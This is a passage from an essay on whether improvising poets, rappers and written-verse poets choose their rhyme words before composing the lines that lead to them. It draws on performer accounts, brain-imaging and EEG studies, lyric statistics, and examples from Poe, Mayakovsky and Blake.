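In a duel, a singer can prepare an ending during the rival's turn, but the rival may then say something that makes it useless. Garzia and colleagues write that a singer can prepare an ending regardless of what the rival sings, wait and answer the rival directly in the short time left, or start the verse with a quick reply and finish with a prepared ending. One *bertsolari* complained that a colleague's arguments were so unpredictable that to sing three verses with him "one has to think of six".

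They analyze a duel of eight verses between a housewife and a builder who has spent a week on a small repair in her kitchen. The housewife opens by complaining that he is slow and spends the day looking up her skirt. The builder uses his first three rhymes to deny looking and ends by saying that he works slowly but well. According to their analysis, he had that ending ready and inserted the denial because the accusation was too pointed to ignore. They find the transition clumsy because the last line doesn't follow from the ones before it.

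Of the eight endings, they class four as prepared regardless of what the rival sang, three as direct replies and this one as a mixture. The direct replies are the fourth, sixth and seventh verses, and the authors present verses four to seven as a model of how a duel should develop. But they have to guess at what the singers had in mind. When the housewife suddenly invites the builder to do "a job" on her, he replies to the invitation, and the authors suppose that he dropped whatever he had prepared, though they admit they don't know what he was thinking while she sang.

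### When somebody else supplies the line

Some contest exercises prevent the poet from planning the ending first. In the Basque *puntuari erantzun*, the person who sets the topics sings the opening of a verse, and the *bertsolari* has to complete it at once, in the given rhyme family and on the given subject. Egaña says in *Oral Tradition* that no strategy works here and calls it the purest improvisation in the art. In *puntuka*, two or more singers take turns building one verse, and none of them can plan its ending because they don't know what the next singer will add.

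Singers do complete such verses in front of paying audiences, so they can rhyme under pressure without a planned ending. Egaña's discussion gives no scores, so we can't tell from it how much worse the results are. Championship juries' marks could show this. If a planned ending matters as much as he believes, singers should earn lower marks when someone else begins the verse than they do for their other verses.

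In a popular challenge in Cuba, Puerto Rico and other parts of Latin America, a poet receives someone else's line, the *pie forzado* (forced foot), and must improvise a stanza that ends with it. The stanza is the *décima*, which has ten lines of eight syllables that rhyme *abbaaccddc*, with a pause after the fourth line. In *El pintoresco caso de los «pies forzados»* (2013), Alexis Díaz-Pimienta, a Cuban improviser who has also written theoretical work on the subject, calls the *pie forzado* the most colourful variety of the art.

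In an earlier conference paper, *Sobre la dinamica interna de la improvisación poética* (2003), Diaz Pimienta treats rhyme as a force that helps generate the verse. If the first line of a *décima* ends in *-ada*, the fourth must too. The rhyme limits which words can end the line, and the poet deliberately chooses among those that remain.

*El repentismo onírico y el cerebro repentista* (Díaz Pimienta, 2022) reconstructs step by step how Díaz Pimienta composed one stanza. Two men he knew challenged him to end on the line *alcohólico empedernido* (hardened alcoholic). They were drinking, and he thought they would expect jokes about drunks, so he decided to surprise them. He considered a poem about a bent tree, because drunks stoop. The given line has no article, however, and he needed one, so he put *un* (a) at the end of the ninth line. The eighth line then had to rhyme with *un*, and he thought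 of *zunzún*, a hummingbird. He dropped the tree and made the poem about a bird that staggers through the air "like a / hardened alcoholic".

The seventh line had to rhyme with *empedernido*, and he chose *bebido* (drunk), so the bird arrives at his house after drinking too much. He now had the last four lines. He estimates this took three seconds, perhaps five.

Next he went to the beginning of the stanza and looked for words connected with alcohol that would prepare for the ending. He thought of "bar" and "bottles", and of rain as the hummingbird's drink. *Lluvia* (rain) has few rhymes, so he kept the idea without putting the word at the end of a line. In his two new lines, someone has broken bottles in heaven's bar. He saved them for the third and fourth lines, a trick he calls *enroque*, after castling in chess, and made two others to lead up to them. He composed the fifth and sixth lines,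 the bridge to the ending he already had, only after singing the first four. He therefore made the stanza in the order 7 to 10, 3 and 4, 1 and 2, 5 and 6.

The hummingbird stanza is the best example in these accounts of how much a late word can affect the lines before it. A single syllable at the end of the ninth line changed the subject of the whole poem, including what happens in the first line. But Díaz Pimienta says that he improvised the stanza in a dream, with his dead brother and a former neighbour as the audience, and reconstructed the steps afterwards. The times he gives in seconds are also guesses. He can't explain why he settled on "bar" and "bottles", and says it is as well to leave some loose ends so that it still looks like magic.

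An ordinary *pie forzado* doesn't depend on the poet's memory in this way. The audience knows the last line before the poet starts, so anyone can check whether the earlier lines prepare for it. This is the closest human verse comes to steering, since an outsider sets the final rhyme and then listens to what the poet puts in front of it. But because the challenge forces the poet to work backwards, it shows only that practised improvisers can lead up to a given word within seconds, not how often they do so when they are free to choose.

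### How far to trust the performers

The evidence for how these poets compose comes from their own accounts. Sykäri accepts that skilled improvisers do much of the work automatically, and that this makes it impossible to verify each detail of their method. She relies on the accounts because they agree with one another and with the patterns in the verse.

The agreement between these poets is stronger evidence in some cases than in others. Matas and other Mallorcan performers revived their tradition from the 1990s onwards in cooperation with Basque improvisers and with Díaz Pimienta, whose theoretical book Sykäri's Mallorcan contacts called an improviser's "bible". When a Mallorcan, a Basque and a Cuban all say that the ending comes first, they may partly be repeating a shared doctrine. They also teach the method, and a teacher's description of good practice can easily be tidier than what happens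 when a performance goes badly.

Crete and Finland are better evidence. Improvisers in both places learn mainly alone, without courses or much talk about technique, and most Finnish freestylists don't know of the older rhymed songs in their own language. Both groups still described the same set of methods. However, Sykäri had learned about the Cretan method before she talked to the rappers, so she may have asked them about the steps she expected to hear.

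The verse itself offers some independent support. In all three of Sykäri's traditions, the weight falls on the last line or lines of a unit. In unrhymed traditions that restate a thought in successive lines, such as Finnish *runo* songs, the strong line often comes first and never comes last. Sykäri connects the difference with rhyme, since a poet who begins from the end will put the main point there. Rhyme may not be the whole reason, because jokes also keep the punchline for the end without rhyming, and Sykäri herself compares the improvised couplet to a joke in this respect. A poet might save the best line for the end to surprise people, and would then have a good reason to think of it first even without rhyme.

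All of these poets are experts, and most are champions or teachers. Matas and Servera list building rhymes and sentences automatically among the skills a poet must master before becoming an improviser. Kajo's priming lines now seem to come automatically. He says he was thinking about the next argument and wasn't paying attention to how the rhyme came to him.

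## Brain scans and laboratory studies of freestyle rap

Kajo says that his rhymes come to him while he is thinking about something else. Siyuan Liu, Allen Braun and their colleagues at one of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) reached a similar conclusion in a study published in November 2012. They scanned rappers' brains with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen levels as a sign of which parts of the brain are working harder.

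NIH's summary, *This is your brain on freestyle rap* (2012), describes 12 rappers with at least five years' experience. Each rapper performed two tasks over the same eight-bar backing track. A bar is a group of beats, usually four in rap, and often holds one line. In one task the rapper improvised rhyming lyrics on a subject of his choice, and in the other he performed lyrics he had learned beforehand. According to Live Science's *How Eminem Invents Freestyle Rhymes on the Spot*, Liu recalled that the improvisers often rapped about being in the scanner or about how many albums they had published.

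Jarrett (2012) reports in *Rapping in the brain scanner* that all 12 rappers were male professionals. They had to keep still because movement distorts the images, but they told the researchers afterwards that this had not affected their performance.

Both tasks involve rapping aloud, in rhyme, to the same music, so subtracting one scan from the other removes much of the brain activity from hearing the beat and moving the mouth. This leaves the difference in activity between inventing words and remembering them.

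### What changed when the rappers improvised

While the rappers improvised, activity rose in the medial prefrontal cortex, the inner part of the front of the brain, especially on the left. NIH describes this region as responsible for the motivation of thought and action. Activity fell, especially on the right, in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region on the upper outer side that normally supervises and monitors. Larger rises in the left medial region came with larger falls in the right dorsolateral region.

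Improvising also raised activity in the language areas, in the amygdala, which is linked to emotion, and in areas that help control movement. Jarrett thinks the extra language activity probably reflects the search for rhyming words. It may, but improvisers also had to come up with a subject, a sentence and every other word in the line, which reciting did not require. Isolating the effect of rhyming would require a third task, such as improvising unrhymed speech over the same beat.

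The researchers then found that activity in the medial prefrontal region rose and fell with activity in areas that prepare movement, the left amygdala, and regions on the right side and further back in the brain. They called this a network for "motivation, language, emotion and motor function" and suggested that it might underlie flow, the state of being absorbed in an activity. Such correlations don't show which region influences which, or what information passes between them.

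### The case for less conscious control

Liu and her colleagues interpret the prefrontal pattern as a loosening of supervision that lets words and ideas come without the usual checks. Braun described it as "a relaxation of 'executive functions'" in Scientific American's *Brain Scans of Rappers Shed Light on Creativity*. The article also reports the team's suggestion that a performance could seem to its creator to have happened outside conscious awareness. Michael Eagle, a co-author of the study who raps as Open Mike Eagle, agreed, saying that even the people who improvise are "not 100% sure" where it comes from.

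*Neural Substrates of Spontaneous Musical Performance* (Limb and Braun, 2008) had already found the same rise and fall in brain activity when professional jazz pianists improvised, compared with when they played music they had thoroughly learned. The agreement suggests that the pattern isn't peculiar to rap. It supports the interpretation less strongly, because Braun worked on both studies and both compared improvising with playing or reciting from memory.

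Jarrett expected critics to object to the study's "reverse inference". Other experiments had shown that the dorsolateral region is active when people monitor themselves, so the researchers inferred from its lower activity that the rappers were monitoring themselves less. That inference depends on how specifically the region is linked to self-monitoring, and the region has many functions. Scientific American's *The Neuroscience Lessons of Freestyle Rap*, a commentary on the study, lists attention, working memory (holding information in mind for a short time), willed action and cognitive control.

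Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose that activity in a region falls in 80% of tasks that make people monitor themselves less, and also in 40% of tasks that don't. Someone who thought both kinds equally likely before seeing the scan should now put the chance of reduced monitoring at

0.8 × 0.5 / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5) ≈ 0.67.

The scan has moved the estimate from one in two to two in three, which is useful but far from proof.

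The memorised lyrics raise another difficulty. Braun acknowledged that his view was "a little bit controversial", since some studies of creative behaviour had found more dorsolateral activity. He suggested that those studies had used less creative tasks, such as ones that require recall. But his own comparison task, reciting lyrics that the researchers had chosen, also required recall. If recall raises dorsolateral activity, some of the apparent fall during freestyling may come from a rise during recitation.

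Later work on musical improvisation hasn't settled the matter. Beaty (2015), in *The neuroscience of musical improvisation*, reviewed fMRI studies of pianists, rappers and people without musical training, and concluded that improvisers may draw on motor planning and cognitive control as well as spontaneous thought. In *Creativity in Music* (2025), 16 skilled jazz pianists played "Days of Wine and Roses" from memory, then improvised on the melody, and then freely on its chords. A brain state that included the networks for executive control and language was more common during the freest version. By contrast, *Children engage neural reward structures for creative musical improvisation* (2025) reports that children with little or no musical background showed less activity in control areas when they made up melodies than when they played a scale up and down.

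The two newer studies don't directly contradict each other, because they differ in the players' age and skill and in the comparison task. But they make it hard to argue that improvising simply reduces control. A skilled player improvising over chords has to keep track of where the harmony is going, much as a rapper has to keep track of a rhyme, while a child for whom no note can be wrong does not.

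### Whether a rapper can plan without trying to

The scan might seem to count against rhyme-first composition, since planning sounds like a supervisory task. GBH's *A Peek Inside Rappers' Brains Shows Roots of Improvisation* (2012) describes the frontal area that was less active in improvising jazz pianists as one thought to be responsible for planning.

Rhyme-first composition means choosing the rhyme before the words that lead up to it, whether or not the performer is aware of doing so. People do many things in a planned order without attending to the plan. For example, a speaker who begins a sentence with "either" usually plans to say "or" later without needing to think about it.

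So reduced conscious control, if it happened, would conflict only with deliberate planning, such as silently running through a list of rhymes and picking the best. A practised rapper could have the rhyme word ready just as early without searching this way, and Kajo's description fits this possibility.

In *Language-Based Music*, a doctoral dissertation on rhyme, Ackerman (2022) proposes that improvised rap uses an automatic process and an intentional one at once. The automatic process produces complex language without the rapper attending to its patterns. In the intentional process, the rapper picks a target word, often repeating it silently, and says words that rhyme with it. The rapper says the target itself only when the next one is ready. Sykäri's performers described working in the same order. Ackerman, who has tried to learn improvised rap himself, bases the proposal on earlier research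 and on remarks by rappers such as Harry Mack, who says he is "always looking slightly ahead", but he didn't test it on rappers at work.

Holding a target word in mind should use working memory, and the dorsolateral region contributes to working memory. The fall in that region's activity is therefore some evidence that the scanned rappers weren't holding much in mind, though not strong evidence, for the reasons above. The setting also gave them little to plan for, since they were alone, with eight bars to fill and no opponent or audience. Sykäri's Finnish freestylists said that they plan for a battle and stop planning when they want a free flow, and rapping in the scanner was much closer to free flow than to a battle.

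Liu suspects that creative work has a spontaneous phase, which produces new ideas, and a second phase of revision, which the team couldn't study in freestylers. Rappers can't revise a line the audience has heard, so if they revise at all in freestyle, they probably do it before saying the line. A rapper who thinks of an ending one line early has a couple of seconds to reject it, as Matas does when he thinks of a better one.

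### Why the choice of a word doesn't show up in the scan

Rap tempos vary, but 90 beats a minute is an ordinary one. At that speed a bar of four beats lasts

4 × 60 / 90 ≈ 2.7 seconds,

and eight bars last about 21 seconds. When a group of brain cells becomes briefly active, the blood response that fMRI picks up takes around five seconds to reach its peak and ten or more to fade. By the time the response to one rhyme peaks, the rapper is nearly two lines further on and has chosen at least one more. The responses to successive rhymes run into each other.

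A rapper who chooses late might find the rhyme word half a second before saying it, while one who chooses before starting the line would have it at least two seconds earlier. Both choose eight rhyme words over eight bars, so a scan that averages over the whole performance would record about the same amount of word-finding for each.

By repeating an isolated event many times, researchers can use fMRI to detect timing differences much shorter than the slow blood response it measures. They need to know when each event began, such as when a picture appeared on a screen. This doesn't work for freestyle because nobody knows when the rapper chooses each rhyme.

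Researchers can look for a feature tied to "rabbit" in a language model and check whether it is active at the line break. Even with a perfectly fast scanner, they could not do the same for a rapper, because nobody has a map of a rapper's brain that would distinguish having chosen "rabbit" from having chosen "habit", or from still looking. The rappers' scans show which whole regions of the brain were busier during a performance, and an early choice or a late one could produce the pattern that Liu and her colleagues found.

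### Experts listening to rhymes

Electroencephalography (EEG) uses electrodes on the scalp to record the brain's electrical activity millisecond by millisecond. But these signals are tiny, and the muscles of the jaw and face produce much larger ones when a person speaks, so the clearest EEG results on rappers come from studies in which they listen rather than rap.

Cross and Fujioka (2019), in *Auditory rhyme processing in expert freestyle rap lyricists and novices*, played groups of three invented words, in a steady rhythm, to expert improvisers and people who don't rap. The first two words rhymed, as in "steek" and "preek". The third was a full rhyme ("fleek"), a half-rhyme with the same vowel but a different final consonant ("freet"), or no rhyme ("yame"). Listeners judged either whether they liked the rhyme or whether it was technically perfect.

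The N450, a known marker of rhyme, is a difference between the brain's responses to rhyming and non-rhyming items. In *Event Related Potentials Reveal Early Phonological and Orthographic Processing of Single Letters*, an experiment with letters of the alphabet, it peaked 426 milliseconds after the letter appeared. Cross and Fujioka found it in both groups alike at electrodes towards the back of the head, so basic rhyme detection didn't depend on expertise.

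Other responses did differ between experts and non-rappers. At the front and centre of the head, activity was stronger on the left in non-rappers but not in experts. When experts disliked a half-rhyme, their response on the left side resembled the one to a full rhyme, and their response on the right resembled the one to a non-rhyme. Listeners' brains also showed a slow wave that builds up while a person waits for something expected. In non-rappers, this wave was larger when they judged whether they liked the rhyme than when they judged whether it was correct, which Cross and Fujioka took as a sign of extra effort. The task made no difference in experts, and the researchers suggest that liking a rhyme and judging it correct may be the same process for them.

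The waiting wave is the result closest to planning, because it occurs before the sound arrives. But it reflects readiness for a word that someone else has chosen, and the invented words have no meaning, so the listeners never had to find a word that both rhymed and made sense. A good ear for rhyme presumably helps an improviser, but a person can have one and still be unable to improvise a couplet.

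*Psychoacoustic Similarity Judgments in Expert Rappers and Laypersons* (2023), a follow-up on half-rhymes, also concerns hearing. Rappers and non-rappers accepted half-rhymes such as "freet", "speet" and "yeek" at different rates, and the rappers' judgements followed more closely the features of speech that are easiest to hear. Studies of how rappers choose rhymes will need to use the rhyme families that rappers accept, because other listeners may hear a missed rhyme where rappers do not.

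### Improvised verses compared with written ones

In *What's Different About Improvised Rap?* (2022), the conference version of his study of rappers' lyrics, Ackerman notes that earlier research had looked at the neural basis of improvised rap but not at the words. He transcribed a filmed session from 2007 in which seven expert rappers, among them Nocando and The Saurus, took turns over hip-hop instrumentals. They improvised in the first two rounds and performed written verses in the third, which gave him 14 improvised and seven written verses by the same people. He marked the rhymes by hand and counted phrases as rhyming if their vowels matched.

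| Average | Improvised | Written |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a rhyme, in syllables | 3.13 | 3.64 |
| Number of phrases that share a rhyme | 3.82 | 4.67 |
| Share of all syllables that belong to a rhyme | 40.7% | 43.3% |

The written verses do better in every row, though none of the differences was statistically significant. With only seven rappers, a real difference could easily go undetected. Ackerman points out that rappers sometimes pass off written lyrics as improvised. Any prepared lines in the first two rounds would make the two columns more alike.

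Rappers who improvise three-syllable rhymes, line after line, are probably steering towards the sound before they reach the last phrase, because they would otherwise rarely find a match. Ackerman works with 15 English vowels, which gives 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 possible three-vowel patterns. If all vowels were equally common, a phrase chosen only for its sense would match a given pattern once in 3,375 attempts. A rapper who waited until the last phrase to look for a rhyme, and had 40 phrases that made sense there, would find a match in about one line in 84. The real odds are better, because vowels are not equally common and rappers accept near matches, but they are still poor.

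The same recording partly shows how far ahead a rapper chooses a rhyme. Nineteen of the 21 verses contain 150 to 250 syllables, and a turn lasted about 45 to 60 seconds, so the rate was roughly 2.5 to 5.6 syllables a second. At that rate, three syllables take between half a second and a little over a second. A rapper who matches all three has to be aiming at the right sounds by the time the first one starts. This rules out the most extreme form of late choice, thinking of the rhyme only at the final syllable. It doesn't require planning from the start of the line, and it is consistent with both sound-first and rhyme-first composition.

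Some evidence suggests that beginners choose their rhymes late in the line. Ackerman says that learners often stop in the middle of a line because they can't see how to finish the thought and still rhyme. A rapper who had already chosen the ending shouldn't get stuck this way unless he forgot it. With practice, experts may have learned to choose the rhyme earlier, or they may have become quicker at finding a way to finish the line.

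The meaning of the verses is harder to use as evidence of planning. Ackerman measured how closely related each word was to the 20 that followed it and found no significant difference between improvised and written verses. An improvised verse by Nocando stands out as an exception, with four-syllable rhymes and correct grammar but lines that have little to do with each other. A rapper who chose rhymes late and let them determine the meaning would produce such a verse, but so would one who chose the rhymes first and cared more about them than about the topic. Nocando also has a reputation for this style.

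### How to time the choice

No study has turned up that uses pauses, eye movements or brain signals to time the choice of a rhyme word while someone is rapping live. Pauses would be the easiest to measure. In *Laws for Pauses*, Gilden and Mezaraups (2022) recorded 68 students as they answered questions, gave directions, described a picture and read aloud, and used a computer to mark every silence of at least 250 milliseconds. In a second study, they examined the longer pauses people take while planning an answer, the kind that end in "um" or "uh", and found that these lasted between about 750 and 1,500 milliseconds.

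At 90 beats a minute, a pause of that length would take up between a quarter and more than half of a bar. A rapper can't stop for that long in every line, so most planning has to happen while the rapper is speaking, and pauses will reveal little of it. Rappers also leave gaps for effect, as Kajo does after an argument, and cover hesitation with stock phrases, as Pihel thinks Supernatural does. Even when people read verse aloud, their pauses don't always match the line endings. One student reading Dr. Seuss's "One Fish, Two Fish" ran straight through the line endings and paused in the middle of the list.

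A better method would interfere with the choice, as steering does in a model. Before each line, a screen could show the rapper two possible endings, such as "rabbit" and "habit", and let the rapper choose. On some lines, the screen would cross out one of the words on the first, second or third beat. A rapper who had already chosen would have picked the crossed-out word about half the time, and would then have to switch, causing a delay or a faulty sentence. A rapper who had not yet chosen would not need to switch. On other lines, crossing out an unrelated third word would show how much the flash on the screen distracts the rapper.

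The first beat matters most in this design. Later in the line, the words already spoken may fit only one of the endings, so losing it would hurt even a rapper who had not planned ahead. The design also shares a weakness with the *pie forzado*, since people shown possible endings will probably think about endings sooner than they normally would.

An eye tracker would leave the rapper freer. People usually look at an object shortly before they name it, so a rapper's glances around a room full of objects would reveal some of the words he was about to say. A recording of Supernatural's eyes might have helped with the "able" and "bagel" rhyme, because a glance at the bagel before he said "able" would be some evidence that he thought of the joke first. The glance wouldn't be conclusive, since George was eating the bagel in front of him.

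## Poets who write the rhyme words down first

In the French game of *bouts-rimés* ("rhymed ends"), one player lists rhyming words and another writes a poem whose lines end with those words in the order given. According to the usual story of its origin, a minor French poet named Dulot complained around 1648 that thieves had taken some valuable papers, including three hundred sonnets. When his listeners were surprised that he had written so many, he explained that they were blank sonnets, with only the rhymes written so far. The story comes from a collection of anecdotes and may have been embellished.

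One list for the game is *breeze, elephant, squeeze, pant, scant, please, hope, pope*. In a stanza written to it, an elephant escapes from the Indian breeze, squeezes through groves of sandalwood and pants in their scented shade. The first few endings fit easily. By the seventh line the elephant "yields to dreams of hope", a phrase that adds little beyond the required rhyme. "Pope" is harder to place, so the writer turns the other animals into worshippers in the line "Adoring beasts surround their Pope". Because the list was fixed in advance, we know that "Pope" came before "adoring", which a reader of an ordinary poem could only suspect.

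The Latin American *pie forzado* is a task similar to *bouts-rimés*, but its live performers have seconds to solve it, while a *bouts-rimés* player may have hours.

### What paper allows

Outside the game, a poet who writes the rhyme words first can also change them. This makes a large difference to the odds. With the invented numbers used earlier, a late chooser whose first line is fixed finds a fitting rhyme about once in fifty lines. If the poet can still change the ending of either line, there are 40 × 40 pairs of words to choose from, each with a 5 in 10,000 chance of rhyming, and the expected number of rhyming pairs is

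40 × 40 × 5 / 10,000 = 0.8.

Forty good endings for each of two lines is a generous estimate, but a poet at a desk who can't find a rhyme can usually fix the problem by revising the first line, and can do so until the poem is printed. A Cretan singer who chooses both rhyme words in advance can also revise the first line, but only until singing it.

Writers also don't have to memorize rhyme families, as Egaña's improvisers do, because they can copy a family out or look it up. The Broadway lyricist Stephen Sondheim, in *Finishing the Hat* (2010), recommended Clement Wood's rhyming dictionary because it prints the rhymes in vertical columns, which makes a reader less likely to skip any. In 2010 the rapper Eminem showed the CBS programme *60 Minutes* boxes of loose sheets on which he had collected words and phrases, a habit he called "stacking ammo". The boxes show that he stores phrases before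 he has a song for them, but not whether he then chooses the end of each line first.

### Poe and "Nevermore"

In *The Philosophy of Composition* (1846), the best-known account of a poem composed from its ending, Edgar Allan Poe explains how he wrote "The Raven". In the poem, a man grieving for a woman named Lenore questions a bird that always answers with the same word.

By his own account, Poe first settled the length and melancholy tone of "The Raven", and then decided that each stanza should close with a refrain of a single word. He chose the word's sound first, a long *o*, which he thought the most sonorous vowel, with an *r* after it. He then looked for a melancholy word with that sound, and "Nevermore" was "the very first which presented itself". To give a reason for the word's repetition, he thought of a creature that could speak but not reason. He considered a parrot before he settled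 on a raven.

He says he started writing only then, and that he began near the end. The first stanza he wrote is the sixteenth of eighteen, in which the man asks whether he will embrace Lenore in paradise. Poe wanted to write the climax first so that the earlier questions could build up to it. He would have deliberately weakened any stanza earlier in the poem that turned out stronger.

On this account, Poe composed the refrain sound-first and the rest of the poem rhyme-first. Four of the six lines in every stanza end in the sound of "Nevermore", so choosing that refrain committed him to one rhyme family throughout the poem's 108 lines. "Lenore" belongs to the same family, but Poe had already published a poem called "Lenore" in 1843, so the name may have led him to the refrain.

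There are good reasons to doubt Poe's whole account. In their notes to the essay, Levine and Levine (2009), in *Philosophy of Composition*, write that for many readers the passage on "Nevermore" is the strongest evidence that Poe was being playful or even satirical. They also point out smaller inaccuracies. Poe opens by misquoting a letter from Charles Dickens about William Godwin writing his novel *Caleb Williams* backwards. Dickens wrote that Godwin began with the last volume, and Poe changed this to the second. Poe also claims that nobody had attempted anything like the stanza of "The Raven", although he had recently reviewed a poem by Elizabeth Barrett Browning with a very similar one. Levine and Levine think readers should never trust him on originality.

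Some critics compare Poe's essay "The Philosophy of Composition" with his detective stories, in which the hero explains a solution after he has reached it. Poe wrote the essay as a lecture, to take advantage of the success of "The Raven" the year before. There is no known working draft of the poem to confirm the order of the steps he describes.

Rubin and Wallace found that sound and meaning together can leave only one obvious word, so Poe's claim that he could not possibly have missed "Nevermore" might honestly describe how it felt. His essay is much weaker evidence that he came up with the raven, the dead woman and the sixteenth stanza in the order he gives.

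### Mayakovsky's missing rhyme

The Russian poet Vladimir Mayakovsky gave a more useful account, because he printed the versions he rejected. It appears in Mayakovsky's *Wie man Verse macht* (1960), the German edition of an essay of 1926 that English readers know as *How Are Verses Made?*

Mayakovsky rarely composed at a desk. The writer Elsa Triolet recalled that he worked "from morning to night" wherever he was, even while flirting (quoted in ArtsJournal, 2023). By his own estimate, he spent ten to eighteen hours a day collecting rhymes, alliterations, images and themes without knowing where he would use them. He kept most of them in his head and wrote down the difficult ones. One night, after two days of looking for a way to describe a lonely man's tenderness, he thought of a soldier who cherishes his one remaining leg. Half asleep, he wrote "only leg" on a cigarette box with a burnt match,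 and in the morning it took him nearly two hours to remember why.

His example in the essay is a poem about Sergei Yesenin, a popular poet who killed himself in December 1925 and left a farewell poem. Mayakovsky wanted to counteract the effect of the farewell poem. For three months he had only a few stored rhymes. Then, on a short walk through Moscow to collect an advance, he made more progress than he had on a whole lecture tour.

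He began with rhythm. As he walked, he hummed syllables with almost no words, and the words gradually appeared. He says the first word to come is usually either the most important word for the meaning or the word that needs a rhyme. In his first version of the stanza with words, three of the four lines already had their endings, and hummed syllables filled some of the gaps.

| Line | Final rhyme word | Final sense of the line | First version with words |
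|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *inoy* (other) | You have gone, as they say, to the other world | Ending in place, with five blank syllables in the middle |
| 2 | *vrezyvayas'* (cutting into) | Emptiness. You fly, cutting into the stars | "Perhaps you are flying", then six blank syllables |
| 3 | *pivnoy* (beer hall) | No advance for you, no beer hall | Complete, but too long |
| 4 | *trezvost'* (sobriety) | Sobriety | Ending in place, after seven blank syllables |

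Mayakovsky finished the first line, then the third and the fourth, where he deleted all the blank syllables and kept only the word "sobriety". The second line still needed a rhyme for it. The obvious one was *rezvost'* (friskiness), which would have given "I know your friskiness". He rejected it because a listener who hears one word already expects the other, which he says happens with nearly all rhymes of noun with noun or verb with verb. *Rezvost'* would also have made the stanza ironic too early.

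He considered replacing "sobriety" with an easier word, or adding something after it so that the line would end differently. He did neither, because he always put the most characteristic word at the end of the line and found a rhyme for it, however hard that was. He repeated the sound *rezv* to himself, listening for associations, until he came to *vrezyvayas'*. Then he replaced "perhaps" at the beginning of the line with *pustota* (emptiness), because *pustota* contains the *t* and *st* sounds of *trezvost'* that the new rhyme lacked.

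The last word of the fourth line therefore determined how the second line began and ended. Like the Cretan poet who chose *pelátes* before *domátes*, Mayakovsky wrote an earlier line to suit a later word. He also had time to try an ending, reject it and look for another, and he expected to write only eight to ten lines a day when he worked properly.

Mayakovsky admits that he has simplified the process and made it look more rational than it was, though he insists that the work basically follows this scheme. He may have tidied up the rhythm in particular, since the finished second line has twelve syllables, as many as the line he says he first hummed, and he could easily have written out the humming afterwards. His reasons for rejecting *rezvost'* are more convincing, because they fit the poem and a reader can check them.

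### Drafts

A working draft is better evidence of how a poet composed than an essay written afterwards, since the poet didn't write the draft to explain a method. The clearest sign of rhyme-first composition would be a column of rhyme words down the right side of a page, with the rest of each line blank. A rhyme word that the poet changed after writing the line would suggest that the poet chose the rhyme later.

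One stanza in the printed version of William Blake's "The Tyger" ends with the rhymes "grasp" and "clasp". In his draft, on page 109 of the notebook that David Erdman edited as *The Notebook of William Blake* (1973), the first of these lines originally ended in "arm". Blake crossed this out and tried both "grasp" and "clasp" there before he settled on "dread grasp", with "clasp" at the end of the next line. He evidently began the line before he had its final ending, but once he had the two rhyme words, he could try each in either place.

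Blake also crossed out a whole stanza on the same page. In its five lines, "deep" rhymes with "steep" and "mould" with "rolld", but "woe" rhymes with nothing. He seems to have written the "woe" line for its sense and never found a rhyme for it. He may have had a rhyme in mind and changed his plan, but there is no sign of one on the page.

While drafting "A Lament" ("O world! O life! O time!"), Percy Bysshe Shelley wrote out nonsense syllables such as "na na" to fix the rhythm before he had the words, as Bennett Weaver showed in *Shelley Works Out the Rhythm of A Lament* (1932). This resembles Mayakovsky's humming, but Shelley's draft is better evidence that a rhythm can come first, because he wrote it while composing and Mayakovsky was relying on memory.

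Two poets are too few to show how common any of these orders is. Keystroke logging, which researchers use to record every insertion, deletion and pause as people write prose, could help. If poets composed couplets on a computer, the log would show whether they typed the last word before the rest of the line, and how often they went back to change the ending of the first line. Nobody seems to have published such a study of rhymed verse.

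### Poets and critics who put something else first

A. E. Housman, the English poet and classical scholar, described a different experience in his lecture *The Name and Nature of Poetry* (1933). On afternoon walks, a line or two, and sometimes a whole stanza, would come to him with only a vague idea of the poem it belonged to. Two stanzas of the last poem in *A Shropshire Lad* came to him in their final form as he crossed Hampstead Heath, and a third came after tea. He had to compose the fourth deliberately, writing it thirteen times and taking more than a year to get it right.

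Housman was not aware of choosing the rhymes in the stanzas that came to him complete, but something in his mind must have matched them, as with Kajo's rhymes. So his account is evidence against deliberate planning, but it doesn't show which word was ready first.

Critics have long complained about verse in which the rhyme seems to have decided the meaning. Alexander Pope, who rhymed nearly everything he wrote, made fun of lazy rhymers in *An Essay on Criticism* (1711), where he wrote that wherever one line has a "cooling western breeze", the next has it whispering through the trees. He was mocking predictable rhymes, and Mayakovsky disliked *rezvost'* for the same reason. Others objected to rhyme altogether. *Why Rhyme Pleases* (Jarvis, 2011) quotes the eighteenth-century writer Thomas Sheridan, who called rhyme a "trifling and artificial ornament" and blamed it for distracting people from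 the natural beauty of verse. The poet Edward Young regretted that Pope had translated Homer into rhyme.

These complaints concern the finished poem. A poet who chooses "trees" first can write a dull line, and so can one who writes about a breeze and then uses the most obvious rhyme. Choosing the rhyme late may even make the expected one more likely, because the writer has little time or room to look for another.

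The American critic W. K. Wimsatt argued in "One Relation of Rhyme to Reason" (1944) that a rhyme is most effective when the two words sound alike but differ in meaning, and preferably in part of speech. Two nouns with similar roles in their sentences make a weak pair. In Pope's *The Rape of the Lock*, Queen Anne is a ruler whom three realms "obey", and at Hampton Court she sometimes takes counsel and sometimes "tea", which in Pope's day rhymed with "obey". Rhyming a verb about royal power with the name of a drink makes the queen slightly ridiculous.

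The critic William Empson remarked that English is lucky because a subject and its verb can't usually rhyme. In the present tense, normally only one of them ends in *-s*, as in "the cook looks" and "the cooks look".

W. K. Wimsatt preferred Pope's rhymes to Chaucer's, which he found rather tame. In *Rhyme/Reason, Chaucer/Pope, Icon/Symbol* (1994), James Wimsatt replied that standards suited to Pope don't fit Chaucer, whose rhymes help to organise the sounds into a pattern that has value apart from the words' meaning. The objection is reasonable, since nobody has to use rhyme for wit, but pairs from the same grammatical class are still easier to find, like the two Greek verbs in Sifakis's tavern couplet.

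Because "grab it" is a verb with its object and "rabbit" is a noun, the rhyme meets W. K. Wimsatt's standard and might have taken more searching. But meeting the standard doesn't show when the search happened. Mayakovsky, for example, found his unusual rhyme last, after writing the rest of the stanza.

### Writing and revising in a scanner

The team that scanned freestyle rappers in 2012 later studied poets, who can revise their lines. In *Brain activity and connectivity during poetry composition*, Liu, Erkkinen and colleagues (2015) used fMRI to compare brain activity while people composed poems and while they revised them. To examine the writer's experience and the quality of the poems as well, they recruited both expert poets and novices and had independent judges rate the results.

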